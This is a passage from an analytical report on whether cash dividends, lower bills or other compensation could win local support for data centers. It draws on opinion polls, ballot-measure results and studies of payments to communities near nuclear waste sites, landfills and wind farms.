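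The two polls also allow a more favorable reading. If only slightly more than half of voters refused in October, nearly half would have accepted some payment, although only a quarter were not opposed in August. Up to a quarter of voters would then be opponents whom a payment could win over. If 70 percent refused, that group would shrink to about 5 percent. These figures are rough because the two polls questioned different people, and they depend heavily on the exact refusal rate.

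### Why a stated price can differ from behavior

Asking people about hypothetical payments makes resistance to data centers look stronger than it is. A respondent who dislikes technology companies can answer that no amount is enough, but might hesitate to refuse a real check for $10,000. People who do name a price have a reason to aim high, as they would in any negotiation.

Respondents may also have imagined that they could stop the data center by refusing the payment, which a single household usually can't do. If the project is going ahead anyway, most people would probably take the check. They might still speak against the project's next phase, so payments don't guarantee developers the support, or at least the silence, that they need from residents.

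Real offers can also win less support than hypothetical ones. The payment in a survey is certain and unconditional, while NorthPoint's depends on the building being finished. A person can name a price to a pollster in private but may not want to defend it to angry neighbors. "Near" could mean half a mile or ten miles, so someone who pictured a distant site might ask for much more if the real one were next door.

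Heatmap's question also covers only one of the payments that Trump mentioned. A yearly dividend could be worth more than it seems. At a discount rate of 5 percent, $1,000 a year with no end date is worth $20,000 today, twice the median price. But residents may doubt that a company will keep paying for decades.

A lower electricity bill could also get a different response, because it removes a harm that people expect from the data center and seems less like payment for their consent. Teacher bonuses would pay most respondents nothing, so the smallest sum they would accept for themselves is barely relevant. They would have to decide whether better-paid teachers were worth living near a data center.

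The University of Virginia researchers also asked more than 3,200 adults to name a price for their support. The National Security Institute describes public support as "costly and scarce." In a separate experiment, the institute tested which local investments people would prefer.

### Polls on bills, taxes and local investment

Polls about avoiding costs look much better for developers than Heatmap's question about cash. Fernandez (2026), in *People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain'*, reports that three-quarters of respondents in a September survey would be more supportive if developers offset residents' costs instead of raising them. However, "more supportive" includes people who would go from strongly opposed to mildly opposed, so it is easier to say yes to this question than to accepting a data center.

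Third Way, a center-left think tank, surveyed 1,000 registered voters in March with the Democratic polling firm Impact Research. Seventy percent worried that data centers would raise their utility bills. Policies that make technology companies cover their costs had much broader support than a national moratorium on construction. In October, *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) similarly reported that support for statewide moratoriums softened if AI companies committed to pay the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental harm.

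These results are less encouraging because companies have already tried something similar. Seven of them signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March, but opposition in Annenberg's surveys rose 12 points over the next four months. People may not have heard of the pledge, or may not have believed it. Developers at public hearings have to persuade residents that a company will keep its promise, which pollsters can simply ask respondents to assume.

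The Rainey Center, a policy organization, tested arguments in favor of data centers. The argument closest to a dividend, that data centers' taxes lower property taxes for people nearby, had net support of 36 points. Net support was similar for a claim that data centers bring their own power and recycle water (37) and for one about blue-collar jobs (35). *Polling shows American voters divided but open to data center growth* (Knowles, 2026) also describes national results suggesting that jobs and local investment can build support.

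These results suggest that people want companies to cover their own costs, which is the aim of the March pledge. They do not show how large an extra payment people would want in return for accepting a data center, and they provide little evidence of how many would welcome one in exchange for such a payment.

### What the midterm results can show

Democrats won the midterms on November 3, and Rasmussen referred to a "Democrat-Controlled Congress" in a headline later that month. Heatmap News says Democrats campaigned heavily against data centers and concludes that Trump's dividend "appears to have backfired."

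The article's evidence supports the weaker conclusion that the proposal failed to help Republicans. Heatmap reports that the idea "didn't stop the bleeding" for the party and that payments did little to move the public. To show that the proposal backfired, Heatmap would need evidence that Republicans did worse, or that opposition to data centers grew more, than if Trump had never mentioned a dividend.

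A national election can't provide that evidence. Voters were judging the president, the economy and their local candidates as well as data centers, and the president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterms since World War II. Trump posted about the proposal 13 days before Election Day, when many people had already voted. Almost nobody had received a payment. Because Trump made the proposal to the whole country at once, there is no similar group of voters who could not have heard it.

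Party votes are also an unreliable measure of opinion on data centers because Republicans opposed them too. Pogorelec notes that Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, imposed a statewide moratorium in August. A Texan who wanted to stop data centers therefore had no obvious reason to vote against him.

The results are even harder to interpret because Trump had separately promised a $5,000 "dividend" if Republicans won the midterms, which had nothing to do with living near a data center. Nearly half of voters approved of that promise, but few said it would affect their vote, according to Rasmussen Reports' *47% Favor $5,000 ‘Trump Dividend’ Idea*. Political Wire's *Only 13% of Voters Buy Trump’s Promise of $5,000 Checks* (2026) quotes the data journalist G. Elliott Morris, who found that 62 percent of respondents thought Trump made the promise mainly to win votes, while only 13 percent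 thought he intended to send the money. Seventy-one percent of adults, including 53 percent of Republicans, called it inappropriate for a president to promise payments that depend on his party winning.

Voters who had heard that promise could easily have confused the two dividends or dismissed the second because they distrusted the first. A company that signs a contract with a town before the election season might not face the same disbelief.

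Rasmussen's polls are more useful here than the election results because Rasmussen asked about local data centers both before and after Trump's remarks. Opposition rose from 52 percent in July to 57 percent in mid-November. If the July sample was about as large as November's, the margin of error on the change is about 4 points, so the increase is probably real but could be small. We can't tell from the polls whether the dividend proposal caused any of the increase, because opposition had been growing since at least the start of the year and the campaign gave people new reasons to take a side. But the increase makes it unlikely that the proposal won over many people nationally.

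### Votes on local ballot measures

Local ballot measures avoid some of these problems because they concern only data centers. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. Williams's *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (2026) reports that data centers lost 40 of the 41. Bloomberg found only one town that voted in favor.

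Other counts differ slightly. Marketplace's *Data centers were on the ballot. They lost* (2026) mentions more than 40 measures. Hatfield (2026) writes in *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* that at least 38 jurisdictions voted to limit or ban data centers. Some of the difference may come from places that voted on more than one measure, but all the counts show voters opposing data centers.

Unlike answers to a poll, these votes also had consequences, at least where the result was binding, because a ban could mean giving up tax revenue. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control among voters' concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasizes anger over utility costs and pollution.

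Majorities of the size found in several national polls could produce almost the same result as the 40 to 1 score. If opposition averaged 65 percent, and about two-thirds of towns were within 8 points of that average, data centers would lose in about 97 percent of towns. The score therefore does not mean that nearly all voters were opposed. The towns that voted were also not typical, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized.

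The measures also differed in content. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker of these votes, includes bans, limits on megawatts, zoning referendums and advisory questions. A voter who would accept a data center in return for $2,000 a year can't express that when the only choice is for or against a ban. That voter might also support a temporary moratorium, since a town that can refuse a data center has more power to demand a better deal.

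The tracker also covers votes on agreements with data center developers. These votes are closer to a test of the dividend, because if an agreement specified the payments, residents would know the amount, the company and the site when they voted. A single defeat would still not show whether they objected to the payment, the size of the project or the developer. Researchers would need to compare votes on similar projects with different payments.

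## Studies of payments to communities near other unwanted facilities

Companies and governments have paid the neighbors of landfills, nuclear waste sites and wind farms for decades, so researchers know more about these payments than about data center dividends. The results conflict. In a Swiss survey, an offer of money halved the share of people willing to accept a nuclear waste site, but many American towns accept landfills in return for a fee.

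### The economic case for compensation

A landfill or a data center serves people over a wide area, but its noise, traffic and risks fall mostly on the people nearby. If the gains exceed the local losses, those who gain can compensate the neighbors in full and still come out ahead. Economists call such a deal a Pareto improvement, because it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Without the payment, the project might still add to the country's total wealth, but it would leave the neighbors worse off.

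A deal of this kind is possible if

G ≥ L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ

where G is what the developer gains by building at this site and L₁ to Lₙ are the losses of the n households nearby. G is usually much smaller than the project's profit. A company that could build almost as well in the next county gains little from this particular site and won't pay much for it. Towns with a scarce power connection can therefore ask for the most.

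Suppose a site is worth $20 million to a developer, and if it builds there, 900 households would lose $2,000 each and another 100 would lose $50,000 each. The losses total $6.8 million, so the developer can cover all of them and keep $13.2 million. With equal checks, like those in Hazle Township, the developer could cover the 100 worst-affected households only by paying all 1,000 households $50,000 each. That would total $50 million, more than the site is worth, so the developer would build elsewhere.

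The argument also assumes that money can make up for the loss. It can replace lost value in a house or pay for thicker windows, but a parent who thinks a facility will make their child ill may not accept any amount. And because residents usually accept the facility before they are paid, they need to believe the promise of payment. Many Americans doubt voluntary promises. The Rainey Center found that 56 percent of voters supported the Ratepayer Protection Pledge and 14 percent opposed it, but 61 percent wanted Congress to turn it into binding law and 15 percent thought a voluntary commitment was enough.

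### The Swiss nuclear waste survey

In 1993 Switzerland was looking for a place to bury low- and medium-level radioactive waste, and the village of Wolfenschiessen was a leading candidate. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee had interviewers ask people in the area how they would vote at a town meeting if the federal parliament decided to build the repository in their community. The interviewers then asked the same people again, adding that parliament would pay every resident of the host community a yearly sum, funded by Swiss taxpayers.

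Acceptance of the repository fell from 50.8 percent of the 305 respondents without the payment to 24.6 percent with it. In a second survey, of 206 residents, it fell from 41.0 to 27.4 percent. *Crowding-out* (2013), on the blog Solving for Pattern, reports both results from the economists' 1997 paper, *The Cost of Price Incentives*.

The size of the offer made no difference. The first offers ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500 per person per year, in a place where a typical household earned about $4,600 a month. Interviewers then raised the offer for those who refused, to as much as $8,700, and only one person changed their mind.

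### Why acceptance fell

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee attributed the drop to crowding out, in which money weakens people's civic or moral reasons to agree. Frey (1997), in *From the Price to the Crowding Effect*, calls it the only effect that systematically works against the rule that people do more of something when it pays better. For example, a villager might accept the repository because the waste has to go somewhere and the experts chose this valley. If parliament then offers money, the villager may start to think of the repository as a deal and decide that it is a bad one.

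The two effects can operate at once, and the survey measures only their sum. Acceptance fell by 26 points, so at least half of the people who had originally accepted must have changed their minds. If the money persuaded anyone else to accept, even more of the original group must have changed their minds.

A rival explanation is that residents took the offer as a sign of danger. They can't easily judge the safety of a repository, so they may reason that parliament would not pay so much for something harmless. The economists asked whether people saw a link between the size of the payment and the level of risk, and only about 6 percent did. Larger offers also won no less support than smaller ones, which is further evidence against this explanation. But any payment at all could still suggest danger, even if the amount adds little.

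The interview format may also have caused some of the drop. The same people answered both questions in a row, so they could see what the money was meant to change. Refusing had no consequences for them, and some may have wanted to show that they could not be bribed. Randomly assigning each person to hear only one version would have avoided this problem.

The village's later vote is a reason to doubt that offering money always reduces support. In the mid-1990s, a majority of Wolfenschiessen's voters backed the repository under a plan that included yearly payments to the community, although the survey had suggested that only a quarter would accept a paid deal. Voters across the canton blocked the repository in 1995 and again in 2002. The village vote is not a clean test, because the payments would have gone to the community and not to each resident, and nobody knows how the village would have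 voted without them.

Research in Nevada suggests a third possibility, that payments have no effect on support. In the late 1980s, Howard Kunreuther and colleagues asked Nevadans about the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain and found that yearly tax rebates of $1,000 to $5,000 did not significantly raise support. Kunreuther and Doug Easterling later concluded in a review that compensation can help site facilities that people consider fairly safe, but seldom helps when they fear for their health.

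Evidence on crowding out in other settings is also mixed. In some experiments, small payments reduced the effort people put into a task they had been doing for free, while large payments did not. But rewards have increased blood donation, which people usually regard as a civic duty.

### Landfill fees

Many American landfills pay their host community a fee, often for each ton of waste. Robin Jenkins, Kelly Maguire and Cynthia Morgan studied about a hundred large, privately owned landfills in *Host Community Compensation and Municipal Solid Waste Landfills* (2004). The fees were higher where residents took part in the negotiations, where the community had hosted a landfill before, where the company had more resources, and where state law set a minimum.

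Because the sample covers only landfills that companies built, it can't show whether the fees persuaded the towns. Some might have accepted a landfill for nothing, and other towns presumably refused one despite a generous fee. The study is more useful as a guide to bargaining. If the same pattern holds for data centers, a town should do better by letting residents into the negotiations than by waiting for a company to announce a sum, as NorthPoint did in Hazle Township, and the companies' wealth should also raise the price.

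A fee per ton rises with the amount of waste, so the payment tracks the burden on neighbors. A data center could similarly pay a fee per kilowatt-hour. At a tenth of a cent, a campus that draws a steady 600 megawatts would owe about $5.3 million a year, more than twice what Digital Realty's credits in De Soto would cost. Unlike property tax, the fee wouldn't shrink as the servers lost value.

### Cash, community funds, lower bills and shares

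Wind farms resemble data centers more closely than landfills do, because private developers build them in rural areas and neighbors complain mostly about noise and the view. Researchers led by Ben Hoen at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory surveyed 1,705 people living within five miles of a large American wind turbine. They reported in 2019 that only 8 percent had a negative opinion of the local project, and that people who had received compensation tended to be more positive. But much of this money goes to landowners who leased their land to the project and may have liked it from the beginning.

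In Britain, developers of onshore wind farms commonly pay a community fund £5,000 a year for each megawatt. If every developer pays the same rate everywhere, residents have less reason to see the money as an attempt to buy off their town in particular than they would if the developer had negotiated the amount with them.

It is unclear whether people prefer such a fund to cash. Carol Mansfield, George Van Houtven and Joel Huber argued in *Compensating for Public Harms* (2002) that people prefer public goods, such as parks, to money. A later survey experiment showed nearly 600 Boston residents images of proposed housing near them and varied what the developer offered. The form of compensation made no difference. Compensation raised support for market-rate housing but not for affordable housing, even among renters, who were generally less wealthy than homeowners.

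The split in the Boston results matters for data centers. Both kinds of building bring construction noise and traffic, so if those were the only objections, money should have helped with both. Opponents of affordable housing may have objected to the type of project, which the payment did not change.

Shared ownership gives residents a stake in a project's success. In a 2010 study, Charles Warren and Malcolm McFadyen compared residents of Gigha, a Scottish island whose community owned its wind turbines, with people in nearby Kintyre, where companies owned the turbines. Most people in both places supported wind power, but the islanders were more positive. Gigha's residents had also bought their whole island a few years earlier, so they were an unusually cooperative group.

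From 2009, Danish law required developers to offer local residents at least 20 percent of the shares in a new wind project. Residents had to buy the shares, which favored people with savings and exposed them to possible losses. In 2020 Denmark replaced the share offer with a yearly bonus for the households closest to the turbines. This bonus is probably the nearest existing model for a data center dividend, though unlike most American proposals, it pays according to distance.

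A Yale survey finding about data centers is easy to misread because two sources describe it differently. Mountain West News Bureau's *A new study shows public opposition to data centers could change* (2026) reports that three-quarters of people would be more supportive of data centers if developers offset their costs. *Voters are skeptical of data centers, but they support Homegrown Energy* (2026), from Rewiring America, the advocacy group that worked on the survey, reports that 74 percent support requiring new data centers to invest in household energy upgrades, such as heat pumps or rooftop solar panels.

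A person can favor that requirement and still oppose the data center. In the same survey, 58 percent of registered voters opposed building data centers in their area. The 74 percent support for the requirement therefore gives little idea of how many opponents cheaper power would win over.

### Experiments on data centers

No published experiment appears to have offered randomly chosen groups different payments for accepting a data center and compared their support. Researchers have come close in several ways, and the University of Virginia's National Security Institute has done the most of this work.

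In June 2026, the UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked more than 3,200 American adults to imagine that a technology company was negotiating with their local government. The deal would give every resident a one-time tax rebate. Respondents who did not already support a local data center named the rebate for which they would say they supported one. The median was $10,000, but 22 percent of this group would accept only a payment of more than $1 million.

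The Virginia survey's median of $10,000 matches the one in Heatmap's October poll, but Heatmap found that a majority of voters would refuse any amount. In the Virginia survey, about 2,640 respondents, or a little over 80 percent, did not support a local data center. If the median covers all of them, about 41 percent of the sample would switch for $10,000 or less, bringing total support to nearly 60 percent. The total would be lower if the median leaves out people who refused every amount.

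The wording may explain part of the difference, since a tax rebate that a local government negotiates for everyone sounds more respectable than cash from a developer. Opinion also hardened between June and October. The Virginia survey still suggests that a payment could win majority support if it came through the right channel.

Winning that majority would be expensive. The rebate goes to each resident, so a family of three would get $30,000, three times NorthPoint's check. The institute puts the cost in a median-sized county at $240 million. A company building a $40 billion campus could afford that, but it would take 15 years to cover from the $16 million annual surplus in the hypothetical county described earlier.

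The price also rose with income. The median was $10,000 for non-supporters in households earning less than $75,000, $25,000 for those earning $75,000 to $150,000, and $50,000 for those earning more. If typical incomes in the three groups are $50,000, $110,000 and $200,000, each median is between a fifth and a quarter of a year's income. Companies seeking the cheapest consent would therefore build in poor places. According to the economic argument, this is efficient because residents there value the money more, but it also means that poor families would accept the noise for a sum that rich families would turn down.

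The institute asked only non-supporters to name a price, so their answers could only add to support. The survey therefore can't show whether money drives supporters away, an effect called crowding out. The researchers would have had to ask supporters too, as Frey and Oberholzer-Gee did.

Another National Security Institute study used a better method to answer a different question, what people want developers to invest in. Researchers randomly assigned people to one of four conditions and measured their opinions before and after. This design can separate the effect of an investment from the opinions people already held. Testing Trump's proposal would require the same design, but with a range of dollar amounts instead of types of investment.

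In *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* (2025), Jonas Heering and Erik Voeten showed people in Germany hypothetical data centers that varied randomly in the operator's nationality, the energy source, and the effects on electricity prices and the local area. People strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and this preference was large even compared with the effect of a substantial rise in electricity prices. American towns would not object to an American company for the same reason. But if the operator's identity can matter this much relative to household bills, a company that residents distrust may have to pay far more than one they like.

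*Public acceptance of data centers in South Korea* (Yang and Woo, 2026) describes a national survey of about 1,000 people, designed to estimate the compensation they would accept. It also covers shared benefits, including libraries, recreational facilities and district heating, which would pipe waste heat from the servers to nearby buildings. Few other unwanted facilities can offer heat as payment in kind, although it is worth less in Texas, where winters are milder, than in Seoul.

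### How data centers differ from waste sites

Crowding out is probably a smaller danger for data centers than for a Swiss repository. It can only reduce support among people who would accept the facility without payment, and fewer than one in five respondents in the Virginia survey supported a local data center. If half of them changed their minds when offered money, as in Switzerland, support would fall by about 9 percentage points, far less than the survey suggests a $10,000 rebate would add.

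The civic motive is also weaker. A country has to store the nuclear waste it has already produced, and a villager could feel a duty to help. Few people would likely feel that duty toward one of the world's richest companies. Supporters in the Virginia survey mentioned "community" and "the future," so some civic feeling exists, and Trump appeals to it when he talks about competition with China. But most residents would probably see a data center as a business deal from the start and expect a payment.

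The companies' wealth can also make residents less willing to accept an offer. Residents can take a large offer as a sign of how much the site is worth to the developer, as well as how much harm to expect. When NorthPoint sharply raised its first offer within a month, a resident could reasonably conclude that it would pay still more. People may also compare the offer with the company's gain, and refuse $10,000 that would fully cover their losses because it looks tiny beside a project worth billions.

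Health fears make data centers harder to compare with other facilities. Most complaints about data centers concern things residents can hear, see or find on a bill, and money can offset many of these. But Yang and Woo also study worries about invisible risks such as electromagnetic fields. Where those worries are strong, or where gas turbines pollute the air, as in Memphis, the Nevada results may be a better guide than those from wind farms.

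The strongest evidence on how Americans compare these facilities comes from the Virginia institute's experiment, in which 809 adults each judged one of four kinds of facility within 10 miles of home. Cole (2026) reports in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* that people liked warehouses most, followed by nuclear plants, data centers and landfills. Many communities nonetheless host landfills in return for fees, so unpopularity alone doesn't rule out a deal, although people may accept landfills partly because trash has to go somewhere.

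The researchers also asked how much each facility would benefit the respondents themselves, their neighborhood, their town, their state and the country. Data centers were the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home. They ranked last for local benefits but almost level with nuclear plants for national ones. Economists recommend compensation in this situation, where the country gains and the town does not. A third of the people who considered a warehouse mentioned jobs without prompting, all favorably. Only 15 percent of those who considered a data center mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those were skeptical. A dividend could in principle give a town near a data center the benefit that jobs provide near a warehouse.

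But respondents also rated data center developers as the most opportunistic of the four kinds of builder, meaning the most likely to break promises, alter facts or hurt the community to get ahead. So the people who see the least local benefit are being asked to rely on the builders they trust least. A contract that puts money in escrow would help more than a promise of a larger payment.

The experiment randomized the type of facility, so it shows that people react differently to data centers and warehouses, but not that adding local benefits would change anyone's mind. Only about six of the roughly 200 people assigned to the data center made skeptical comments about its jobs. The facilities also differ in jobs, water use, noise and association with AI, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of AI.

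The researchers nevertheless believe that AI is the main reason. *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (Kutner, 2026) reports that Maura Austin, who worked on the study, thinks people are channeling their resistance into data centers. In the institute's own June survey, the most common words in opponents' reasons were "water," "resources" and "environment," which suggests a more ordinary explanation.

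Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed Harvard's November 2025 survey, also disagrees. He told the Salata Institute that Americans weigh the benefits and burdens of data centers as they do those of other big industrial projects. In that survey, about 40 percent supported a data center in their area and 32 percent opposed one, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). Data centers were less popular than auto factories and warehouses but much more popular than petrochemical plants, which 52 percent opposed. Both interpretations may have been right at the time, since opposition to data centers grew quickly in the year between the Harvard survey and the Virginia experiment's publication.

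Safety rules might win more support than money if distrust of AI is now a large part of the opposition. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, in which 57 percent would keep a data center out of their community and 21 percent would allow it if there were no AI-specific rules. When safety rules were attached, opposition fell to 38 percent and a majority was in favor, even without an offer of money to residents.

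The AI Policy Institute campaigns for such rules, and a question that first describes a data center without safeguards makes the safer version look better. Even so, a 19-point fall in opposition is large. A township can't write safety standards for AI models, but a company could agree to them in the contract that sets its payments. The White House Accord has no means of enforcement, so it would give residents little assurance that companies would follow such standards.
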